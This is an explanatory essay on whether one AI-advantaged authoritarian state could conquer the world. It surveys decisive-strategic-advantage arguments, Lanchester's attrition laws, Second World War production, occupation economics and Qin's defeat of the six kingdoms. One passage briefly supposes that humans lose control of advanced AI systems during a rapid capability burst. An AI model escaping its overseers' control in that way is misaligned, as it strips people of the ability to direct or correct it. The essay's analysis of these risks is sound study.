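# Could one technologically superior authoritarian state defeat the rest of the world combined?

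## What it would take for one state to defeat all the others

No state has ever controlled the whole world. A few empires have dominated a continent, but each had rivals it could not reach. Artificial intelligence has revived the question of whether one state could control the world, because AI might give its owner a larger advantage over everyone else than any earlier technology did. People worry most about a techno-authoritarian state, meaning one whose rulers face no effective checks and use advanced technology for control at home and power abroad. China is the usual example, but a former democracy would also qualify if its courts, legislature and voters could no longer constrain its leaders.

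Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many experts expect AGI within a decade, that a few think it has already arrived, and that superintelligence may soon follow.

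Researchers disagree about what conquest would then require. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, attributes to Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, among others, the view that an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, so it must start out very large or outgrow the rest for a while. On this view, takeover by one actor is very unlikely because progress in AI will probably spread across many countries and firms. Kokotajlo calls this a flawed model of how conquest works, citing the Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the early sixteenth century, in which small forces took over far larger societies.

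Christiano made the sceptical case in a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), which also summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually sells the technology because wider use earns more. War gives the group a reason to hoard the technology, but the need for allies pushes it to share, until at most a handful of factions hold it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

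That figure describes a small team, and a great power starts with a much larger share of the world's strength. If strength simply adds up, a state with a share *s* of the total outweighs all the others together once it multiplies its effectiveness by more than (1 − *s*)/*s*. With one per cent of the total it needs a factor of 99, with a tenth it needs 9, and with a fifth it needs only 4. This crude calculation assumes that all the others fight as one, which overstates their strength, and that an army four times as effective is worth the same as one four times as large, which is often wrong. Still, by the sceptics' own rule, the largest states need a far smaller advantage than a company or a laboratory does. Christiano also expected governments to seize the assets of a firm that grew too dominant, but a state with its own army is much harder to expropriate.

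Kokotajlo objects to the rule itself, arguing that a conqueror who recruits allies and takes on opponents one at a time never has to face the rest of the world combined. If he is right, even a factor of 4 could be more than a state needs.

### Advantage, gap and lead time

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires the holder to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. What counts as a sufficient lead also depends on the era. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A nuclear power can already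 wreck much of the world without being able to rule it, and the same entry warns that domination may be much harder than destruction.

A state could have the advantage without using it. Bostrom calls the result of using it a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Technical capability alone is also not a strategic advantage. Katja Grace observes that the copies of an AI might together outperform all of humanity without dominating anyone, because different parties would control them. Similarly, even an excellent AI industry would give a state little advantage in a conflict if its companies sold their best systems to everyone.

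A capability gap is the difference in what two sides' technology can do at a given moment. Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. A one-year lead may mean a trivial capability gap when progress is slow and an enormous one when it is fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that reaching some threshold first may confer very little advantage. They divide AI capability into numbered levels and doubt that any single level gives an actor control over rivals one level below. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29.

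Technological leads also shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying, espionage or independent discovery. AI looks unusually exposed to this because a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who steals a copy of the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out a determined and well-funded state, and they put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3. Rivals can also train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's systems, a method called distillation.

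States balance when they arm or ally to stop the strongest state from dominating them, and this can turn violent early. Rendall and colleagues point out that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past. They doubt that the United States or China would attack the other over an AI programme that looked harmless, given that both have nuclear weapons, but they think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the underlying fear "trampling". A government that expects the leader to use its advantage against the country's survival may accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The leader's advantage can therefore be dangerous even if it is not real. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,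 regard an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a serious security risk in itself.

### Winning, coercing and ruling

A state could defeat the rest of the world in three ways, with quite different requirements. It could win a war by destroying or disarming the forces of everyone who resisted. It could coerce its rivals into giving way because they expected to lose. Or it could govern the defeated by replacing or controlling their governments and making ordinary people obey.

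Writers on AI often have coercion in mind even when they use military language. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" in which the leading state automates AI research, turns its growing lead into new weapons, and then shuts down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Rivals could lose any chance of catching up and still keep their own governments. Some adherents hope for a milder outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest and total control at home. But in the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wants a victorious United States to offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence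 Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how a country at the technological frontier could make a temporary lead permanent without war, by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

Governing the defeated states would be the most demanding task. Occupation has always needed soldiers, officials and informers in proportion to the population, and Amadori and colleagues add that even the winner of an AI race might not stay stable at home.

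All three outcomes assume that the state controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is far from assured. In their view, a very fast burst of AI progress is the most likely way for one state to gain a huge lead, but also a likely way for people to lose control of the systems, in which case no government would hold the advantage. Loss of control is a separate debate, but the possibility somewhat lowers the odds that any human conqueror succeeds.

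### Amodei's argument

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei made one of the fullest cases that a single state could dominate the world. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that supplies American intelligence and defence agencies, so his conclusion that democracies must stay ahead in AI suits the company's business. He also has a close view of the technology.

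Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, taking ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. If one country's military owned all of them and nobody else had anything equivalent, Amodei thinks a war would resemble one "between humans and mice", and he finds it hard to see how the other countries could defend themselves.

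A state could turn this intelligence into power with four tools. Swarms of millions or billions of autonomous drones, each controlled by a powerful AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, could defeat any army and follow every citizen. For surveillance, AI could break into almost any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Propaganda could come through AI personal assistants that learn about their users over years and gradually shape their opinions. AI could also act as a "virtual Bismarck", giving strategic advice on diplomacy, war, research and the economy. Surveillance and propaganda matter most for ruling. Today's autocrats depend on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, a limit that automated enforcement would remove.

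Some people expect nuclear deterrence to prevent such a conquest, but Amodei is not confident that it would survive. Others expect drones to stop drones and cyberdefence to improve alongside cyberattack. Amodei answers that such defences will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. That balance might not hold, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader could keep extending its lead. Even if it did hold, the world could divide into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that could not conquer one another but could each repress their own populations indefinitely.

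Amodei lists four kinds of actor that might attempt this, though discussion usually focuses on China. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI are second, because AI tools need so few operators that leaders could use them to get around the safeguards that normally keep armies and spies from turning on citizens. Non-democratic countries that host large datacentres, and could confiscate them, are third. AI companies, including Amodei's own, are fourth.

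The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about the size of the gap. The comparison with mice follows almost trivially if one country has the geniuses and the rest have nothing, but that premise is disputed, since a country six months behind would have geniuses too. Winning a war also takes hardware, and a billion drones need factories, metals and batteries. Citing work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that military strength may still depend on fielding large numbers of the most important weapons, while progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

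It is harder to judge whether a lead in AI would help a state extend that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead, but they concede that this might not apply to AI-designed improvements in algorithms. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) compares the view that rivals will eventually imitate the leader and converge with the view that a leader could entrench itself permanently, and finds that both often rest on intuition. Amodei estimates that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years at most. How much that delay would matter depends on how fast AI is advancing when it begins.

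In a footnote to the essay, Amodei writes that seizing power is about whether one actor can "amass enough strength to overcome everyone ...". This puts Amodei close to the sceptics, and it is very nearly the standard that Kokotajlo rejects. Amodei and Christiano could agree on what conquest requires and differ only on how quickly AI might provide it. Christiano accepted that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but thought such a jump unlikely.

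### Six conditions

Together, these arguments imply six conditions for lasting dominance of the whole world. A state might coerce the others, or defeat them briefly, without meeting all six.

1. The state must beat larger numbers. No country today has half of the world's people, soldiers or factories, so the quality of its forces has to make up for the quantity on the other side. The Second World War is the largest trial of that exchange.

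2. Its opponents must fail to combine, whether through mistrust, bribery, fear or simple slowness. If they do combine, the sceptics' arithmetic applies in full. The Chinese state of Qin faced six rivals that had every reason to unite against it.

3. Its lead must last long enough for it to build weapons, deploy them and finish the job before diffusion closes the gap. Britain's head start in industry gives some idea of how much time that takes.

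4. Its rulers must be willing to use the lead. Bostrom expected a human group to be more hesitant here than a superintelligence would be, partly because people are averse to risk: a government offered even odds of hegemony or ruin would probably decline. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the United States remained the only country with the atomic bomb for almost four years, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, its main rival.

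5. It must be able to rule afterwards, or at least to stop the defeated from rearming. The American experience in Iraq shows how far this can lie from winning battles, and Amodei's case for AI surveillance amounts to a claim that the distance will shrink.

6. It needs an answer to nuclear retaliation. Several states have a second-strike capability, meaning that they could still hit back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A conqueror would have to remove it with a disarming strike, block it with defences, or advance in ways that never provoke its use. Rendall and colleagues report a split among analysts, with some expecting AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, and the political scientist James Fearon expecting countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

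## The Second World War: better weapons against more weapons

Under the sceptics' rule, an army that is four times as effective is equal to one that is four times as large. Military analysts have argued for more than a century about how far quality can make up for numbers, mostly using equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan gambled that better soldiers and weapons could beat a coalition that had more of nearly everything, and in early 1942 their gamble still looked promising.

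### Lanchester's two laws

Take two forces with *A* and *B* units. Each of the *A* units destroys *a* enemy units a day for as long as it survives, and each of the *B* units destroys *b*. As Fain (1977) explains in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, the simplest case is aimed fire, in which every unit can see its opponents and shifts to a new target after each kill. A side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

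d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating from the starting numbers *A*₀ and *B*₀ gives

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

If the *A* force fights until no enemy is left, then *B* is zero and *A* has √(*A*₀² − (*b*/*a*)*B*₀²) survivors. *A* can win this way only if *aA*₀² is larger than *bB*₀². Under this square law, a force's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a force twice as large inflicts twice the losses and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay describe this as the classical model of a battle of attrition.

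Now suppose that the units know only the general area where the enemy is and fire into it. A shell is more likely to hit something if the area holds more targets, so losses depend on the size of both forces:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Dividing again gives d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*, and integrating gives *a*(*A*₀ − *A*) = *b*(*B*₀ − *B*). Under this linear law, strength is quality multiplied by unsquared numbers, and the exchange ratio stays at *a*/*b* however large either force is. Lanchester thought hand-to-hand fighting worked similarly, because a crowd of swordsmen cannot all reach one opponent. The sceptics' rule about world conquest is in effect the linear law. If modern war is closer to the square law, the rule understates how hard conquest would be for a state with fewer weapons than its enemies.

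### One jet against three propeller fighters

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) use the square law in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. They compare the German Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, with the P-51D Mustang, an American propeller fighter. They put the jet's advantage in lethality at roughly 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, so three Mustangs for every jet were enough to cancel that advantage.

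ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* applies the same calculation to a future battle between 300 autonomous fighters with a quality of 9 and 950 cheap drones with a quality of 1. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 1 × 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 still flying, which is the square root of the difference in strength.

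So the drone side loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300 fighters. That is about 2.2 drones for each fighter, compared with 9 if the numbers had been equal. Because the fighters are outnumbered more than three to one, their ratio starts at only 2.8 and falls as they lose aircraft. The outcome also changes sharply near the break-even point of 900 drones. If the cheap side sends 850, it loses all of them and 99 fighters survive.

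The better aircraft's higher price puts it at a further disadvantage. ScienceBlog reports that RAND estimates a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter. At that ratio, 300 expensive fighters cost as much as 1,410 drones, and the 950 drones that beat those fighters cost a third less than the fighters. If the drone side spends as much as its opponent, its 1,410 drones have a strength of nearly 2 million, and about 1,085 of them survive.

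Under the square law, a weapon that costs *p* times as much must be more than *p*² times as good to be worth buying. At 4.7 times the price, it must be about 22 times as good. A weapon that is nine times as good is worth buying only if it costs less than three times as much. In the past, the side that relied on mass usually had to outspend its opponent. According to the RAND paper, AI could remove that burden. However, the paper's calculation combines a wartime quality ratio with a modern price ratio, and nobody has shown that a Valkyrie is one ninth as good as a J-20.

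### The same sum for the whole world

Under the linear law, a state with a share *s* of the world's military resources needs a quality advantage of (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is the same as the sceptics' odds. The square law requires the square of that advantage.

| Share of world resources | Odds against the state | Quality needed, linear law | Quality needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
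| 33% | 2 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 | 361 |

According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers suspect that 9 to 1 is about as large as a quality advantage ever gets against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, a state would need a quarter of the world's resources to beat all the others at once under the square law, but only a tenth under the linear law. The United States and China each produce between a seventh and a quarter of world output, depending on how one compares prices, so whether either has enough resources depends on which law applies.

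Resources also have to be turned into weapons before they affect a war. A state with 25% of world output that devotes 30% of it to war could match the weapons of all other countries combined if they devote only 10%, but this parity would last only until they rearm. The state would also benefit from fighting its opponents one at a time. Against three opponents its own size, the advantage in weapon quality required by the square law falls from 9 to 3 if it fights them in turn rather than together.

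### How well the laws fit real battles

Both laws assume that killing rates stay constant, every unit is within range of the enemy, all units on a side are alike, and nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. Real battles seldom come close to these conditions, so the laws' poor record is not surprising.

The early results were mixed. A study of the American landing on Iwo Jima found that calculated American casualties matched actual ones reasonably well. But D. Willard, who examined battles fought between 1618 and 1905, estimated an exponent that should have fallen between 0 and 1, with one law at each end of the range, and got values between −0.27 and −0.87. That would mean that outnumbering the enemy made a side's exchange ratio worse. Fain did the same for 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long, and got −0.59. Force ratios were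 also poor predictors of who won.

Part of the explanation is probably that commanders send large forces against strong positions, so a lopsided ratio often marks a hard task. Fain then replaced head counts with a measure of combat power that accounted for weapons, posture, terrain, weather and, where the records permitted, training and morale. The exponent rose to 0.47, roughly midway between the two laws. But the correlation was weak, and Fain admitted that the correction somewhat distorted Lanchester's idea.

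Better data did not settle which Lanchester law best describes real battles. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records of the 1943 tank battle at Kursk and of Germany's last large offensive in the west, in the Ardennes. No basic Lanchester law fitted either battle particularly well or consistently fitted better than the others, and with the right coefficients they all gave about the same result. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

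Lanchester expected modern weapons to make numbers more important than they had been in ancient warfare. The Dupuy Institute, which collects data on historical combat, compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and saw little change in how force ratios related to exchange ratios. The strongest evidence against the jet example comes from Horwood, MacKay and Price, who studied several air campaigns and concluded that air combat does not follow a tactical square law. They found an asymmetry between attack and defence that a single exponent cannot capture.

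This could reverse the outcome of the 300-against-950 battle. Under the linear law, the 300 good fighters win with about 194 left, and stopping them would take 2,700 drones. Under a law halfway between the two, it would take about 1,300. The halfway law requires a quality of about 5 for a state with a quarter of the world's resources, and about 27 for a state with a tenth. All the formulas fit badly, so the two laws are most useful as rough limits, and the truth for most wars is probably somewhere between them.

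### Gaps larger than any in the data

The armies in these studies fought with broadly similar technology. An AI lead worth decades of ordinary progress would be far outside that range, so the formulas could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

Under the square law, enough numbers can overcome any finite gap in quality. A force needs to be only 100 times as large to match opponents who are each 10,000 times as effective. This doesn't hold when the weaker side cannot hurt the stronger one at all, as when riflemen face a bomber at 10,000 metres. In that case *b* is zero, and the attacker's losses don't depend on *B*.

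Fain mentions a less extreme case, S. J. Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, in which a hidden force picks its targets while its opponent fires blindly into the area. If the *A* force is the hidden one, its losses are *bAB* and the opponent's are *aA*. Integrating as before shows that the hidden force wins if *aA*₀ exceeds *bB*₀²/2. If the hidden force spreads out over ten times the area, blind fire hits less often and *b* falls to a tenth, so the force can defeat about three times as many enemies. A state whose AI found enemy units while concealing its own would have the hidden force's advantage even if its weapons were no better than before.

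Superior weapons can also weaken an enemy without destroying anything, because the enemy gives up fighting power to avoid them or guard against them. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* calls this "virtual attrition." Lanchester's equations leave it out because they count only units destroyed.

However, even perfect weapons can run out of ammunition. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014) describes a scenario over Taiwan in which RAND gave American fighters missiles that always hit and Chinese fighters missiles that never did. China still overwhelmed the American force because the Americans could not fly enough sorties. Each missile could destroy only one aircraft, and each fighter carried only a few. In another RAND analysis, discussed in History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own*, superior numbers overcame a 27-to-1 American advantage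 in quality. Both scenarios concern a single theatre with limited bases and a short time to act. A state that could choose when to fight and keep producing munitions safely would be less exposed to this problem.

### What each side produced

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) gives the output of the great powers for each year of the war. The table below shows GDP in billions of international dollars at 1990 prices and weapons in thousands.

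| Year | Allied GDP | Axis GDP | GDP ratio | Allied combat aircraft | Axis combat aircraft | Allied tanks | Axis tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,629 | 686 | 2.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 1939 | 1,721 | 747 | 2.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 1,757 | 835 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 | 22.8 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 | 64.3 | 20.7 | 60.0 | 7.4 |
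| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 | 105.2 | 34.7 | 70.1 | 11.5 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 | 130.0 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 18.7 |
| 1945 | 2,342 | 466 | 5.0 | 66.5 | 15.5 | 35.2 | 4.6 |

Allied GDP includes the United States and the Soviet Union in every year, although neither was in the war before 1941. The table counts their weapons only from when they began fighting. It counts France with the Axis after its defeat in 1940. The Allied weapons for 1940 are all British. The Axis tank figures exclude about 3,000 Italian tanks for which Harrison gives no dates, and the 1945 figures stop at the end of the war.

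The Allies had only twice the GDP of the Axis in 1941, and under the square law the Axis would have had to be four times as good to offset it. By 1944 the Axis had about 24% of the two sides' combined output and would have had to be almost 10 times as good. But the ratio of weapons production changed much faster than the ratio of GDP. In 1940 the Axis built more combat aircraft than Britain did, but in 1942 the Allies built three times as many as the Axis. Over 1942 to 1944 as a whole, the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, 4.7 times as many tanks and 5.5 times as many major warships. To offset that many tanks, Axis tanks would have had to be 22 times as good under the square law and nearly 5 times as good under the linear law.

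The Allies had a smaller advantage in soldiers than in weapons. In 1944 they had 28.6 million people in uniform and the Axis had 14.8 million, so each Allied soldier also had considerably more equipment.

### Why German quality was not enough

Military quality nearly won the war for the Axis early on. Harrison credits the conquests of 1939 to 1941 to surprise, speed and the fighting power of the German and Japanese forces, and quotes the historian Richard Overy's judgment that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome." But the Axis won those victories before its enemies had fully mobilized. In 1939 Germany was already spending 23% of its national income on the military and Japan 22%, while Britain spent 15% and the United States 1%. In 1941 the Axis had slightly more people under arms than its opponents. Part of what looks like superior quality was therefore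 a numerical advantage gained by arming earlier.

The plan depended on a quick victory, and Britain and the Soviet Union held out long enough to prevent one. American GDP then nearly doubled from its 1938 level, and the military share rose to 42%. Harrison thinks the German and Japanese forces could have beaten their opponents at any point in the war if numbers had been equal. That implies the Axis had an advantage in quality, but it needed an advantage several times larger.

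Germany's advantage also kept disappearing. In 1941 its army met Soviet tanks that were better than its own. Germany responded with the Panther, which had armour up to 100 mm thick, compared with 52 mm on the Soviet T-34, and Soviet designers then had to catch up. In the air, Germany's main piston-engined fighter, the Messerschmitt 109G, was not clearly better than its Allied rivals. It reached 630 km an hour, compared with 657 for the British Spitfire IX and 700 for an early Mustang. The Me 262 jet gave Germany a wide lead only in the last year of the war, when it was one type of aircraft in an air force that was already losing.

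Germany's pursuit of quality also limited how many weapons it could produce. German industry relied on small firms, skilled craftsmen and constant improvements to the product, which meant high costs and short production runs. Germany began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943, and output rose quickly when it did. American, British and Soviet factories built a limited range of standard designs with interchangeable parts.

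The eastern front shows that a conqueror could badly misjudge its rivals by counting only their GDP, because a country that mobilises more of its economy can build more weapons than a richer enemy. Soviet GDP in 1942 was only about two thirds of Germany's, yet the Soviet Union built 24,400 tanks that year to Germany's 6,200. It moved 44% of its national product from civilian to military use in two years, a larger shift than in any other great power. It also received American aid, and its army fought well enough to win with a smaller numerical advantage than the western Allies needed.

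Large, poor coalitions can be weaker than their size suggests. In 1938 China's output was 1.4 times that of the whole Japanese empire, but its economy still collapsed under attack. Harrison argues that this happens because poor countries have little food or industry to spare, and their administrations are too weak to redirect it well. Much of the rest of the world's population today lives in poor countries, so if *s* is measured in people, the odds of (1 − *s*)/*s* may overstate the forces a real coalition could field.

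Allied weapons also destroyed much of the Axis arsenal before it reached a battlefield. In CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*, the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien points out that German ground forces received only about a third of the country's munitions output, while aircraft took around half. Bombing and blockade interrupted shipments of raw materials, so many planned weapons were never built. As fuel ran short, Germany and Japan cut pilot training, and from 1943 they lost as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat. By then Germany had pulled its fighters home to defend its cities, which left its armies without air cover.

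O'Brien's account disputes the common view that the Red Army did most to defeat Germany, and many historians would give the land war more weight. But his account exposes a gap in Lanchester's model, which takes the number of units at the start of a battle as given. In the 1940s, the richer side used its air and sea power to reduce the number of units its enemies could bring to battle. A technologically superior state could try the same against a richer coalition by wrecking its factories and transport before the coalition mobilised.

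Lastly, the Allies shared resources. American factories supplied Britain and the Soviet Union, and David Edgerton, also writing for CEPR, calculates that American aid added more than 15% to British economic output in 1944. Germany, Italy and Japan each fought largely with their own resources. The Allies were therefore close to the coalition assumed in the sceptics' rule, in which everyone else fights together.

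### Whether conquest pays

Axis leaders expected conquest to solve their shortage of resources. At their greatest extent in 1942, by Harrison's count, the Axis powers and their allies controlled territory that had produced $1,552 billion in 1938, against $2,069 billion for the Allied side. If the conquered territory had kept producing at its prewar level, it would have cut the odds against the Axis to 1.3 to 1 and the quality needed under the square law to 1.8. If it had produced nothing, the Axis would have had only its original $751 billion, and would have faced odds of 2.8 to 1 and needed a quality of 7.6. If it had produced half its prewar output, the required quality would have been 3.2.

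In practice, Germany gained a good deal from the countries under its influence, but far less than their full value. Scherner and White estimate in *Paying for Hitler's War* that funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and that about the same share of its munitions and materials came from or at the expense of these countries. Germany seized some goods and people outright, but much of what it took went through the banks. It charged occupied countries for their own occupation and bought their goods on credit through clearing accounts. The exporter's central bank paid the exporter in local money, often newly printed, and Germany owed a debt it did not intend to settle soon.

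In the same CEPR collection, Hein Klemann puts the contribution at 28.6% of war costs, including stolen goods and forced labour. Western Europe paid 1,170 Reichsmarks per head and Eastern Europe 90. France supplied as much food as the occupied Soviet Union, and more industrial materials, although German planners had gone east to find both. In the east, armies plundered the region and burned what they could not carry, and Germany, following its racial policy, starved or murdered people whose labour it might have exploited. Eastern Europe lost about 14% of its prewar population.

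Before the war, the economies of occupied Europe had together been about twice as large as Germany's. If they covered 28.6% of the cost, they contributed only about a fifth as much per unit of prewar output as Germany did. Germany extracted more from the industrial west. Harrison reports that it took 30 to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, about half the rate at which it mobilised its own economy in 1942 and 1943. But that output was shrinking. French GDP fell from $186 billion in 1938 to $110 billion in 1943, partly because Germany kept the coal that French factories needed. Round-ups of workers made this worse, and for each young man the Germans caught in Western Europe, two went into hiding.

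Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) gives the strongest case that such losses are not inevitable. It compares the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. In these cases, ruthless occupiers could force industrial societies to collaborate and could take a large surplus from them. Many liberals had believed that modern economies were too complex, and modern nations too proud, for an invader to profit. Wealth made exploitation easier because an advanced society has more to take, and its people depend on wages, rations and transport that an occupier can cut off. Liberman considers it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

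In Liberman's argument, conquest yielded little where the territory was poor, the occupier was unwilling to be brutal, strategic aims came before profit, or there was too little time for investment to bring a return. Alex Danchev, reviewing the book in *Vassals can be good for you*, asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Those examples are a problem for a general theory of empire, but they do little to weaken a claim about rich industrial societies. A more serious problem is that Liberman's best wartime evidence comes from occupations that lasted only a few years, in quiet rear areas that the occupier controlled. The Germans had four such years in France, and the output available to them fell for most of that time.

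Even a modest yield from conquered countries would help a state trying to conquer the world. Under the square law, a state with 10% of world resources needs a quality advantage of 81 against everyone else. If it takes over countries with another 15%, and their resources are worth half as much to it as its own, it has the equivalent of 17.5% against the remaining 75% and needs an advantage of about 18. If they are worth only a fifth as much, the average for Germany across occupied Europe, it needs about 33. Even if they are worth nothing to it, it needs 56, because its opponents no longer have those resources. The state would still have to win those first conquests at close to the original odds, unless the other countries left its early victims to fight alone.

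## Qin and the six kingdoms: a coalition that failed to hold

In the fourth century BC, seven major kingdoms shared what is now northern and central China. They exchanged envoys, spied on one another and fought often, and their rulers knew of no other states of comparable power. Qin, in the west, was one of the weaker kingdoms and had recently lost land to its neighbour Wei. By 221 BC it had conquered the other six, although they had more than a century to unite against it.

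Qin had no decisive weapon that its rivals lacked. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Victoria Tin-bor Hui attributes Qin's success to better administration and ruthless diplomacy that kept its enemies from uniting.

### Shang Yang's reforms

In 356 BC Shang Yang, a minister at the Qin court, began reforms that borrowed heavily from Wei but went further. Officials won their posts by merit, and the nobility lost its hold on government. A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages extended the court's control to individual households. The state gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. By one estimate, the burden was nearly two thirds of a household's output, though historians have no systematic count.

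Qin also conscripted all its men, who served alongside an elite professional force. Soldiers who won battles received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted, surrendered or lost could expect torture or death. Like the Soviet Union in 1942, Qin made up for a modest starting position by mobilising a larger share of what it had. It raised 600,000 men for its last war against the kingdom of Chu entirely from its own people, though that figure comes from ancient chronicles and may be inflated. Napoleon took about as many into Russia in 1812. France may have had more inhabitants than all seven kingdoms together, yet its allies supplied half of his army.

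The reforms made Qin more likely to start wars. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before 356 BC, of which Qin started 11. Between 356 and 221 BC, Qin started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51.

### How the alliances broke

Statesmen of the time called uniting against Qin *hezong*, or "vertical alliance". Qin countered with *lianheng*, or "horizontal alliance", siding with some of its enemies against the rest. Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Meanwhile the six kingdoms fought 27 wars among themselves, and Qin often attacked while they were busy with each other.

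The six kingdoms failed to hold together against Qin because each wanted its neighbours' land and because, for a long time, Qin was not obviously the greatest danger. The eastern kingdom of Qi was the strongest from 341 BC, and Qin caught up only in 288. Qin then helped to turn the alliance-builders against Qi, and a coalition ruined Qi in 284. After that Qin was clearly the main threat, but Han and Wei had already lost their best troops fighting Qin in 293.

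When rivalry was not enough to divide the other kingdoms, Qin used fraud and money. In 312 BC the two strongest, Qi and Chu, had an alliance. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* (about 300 kilometres) of territory to leave it. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without help from Qi, and lost 600 *li* of its own territory and two cities.

Making peace with one rival while attacking another worked just as well. Before invading Chu in 279 BC, Qin asked Zhao, its most capable northern rival, for peace so that nobody would attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory. In 262 Qin turned on Zhao, which held out for two years until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Zhao's commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

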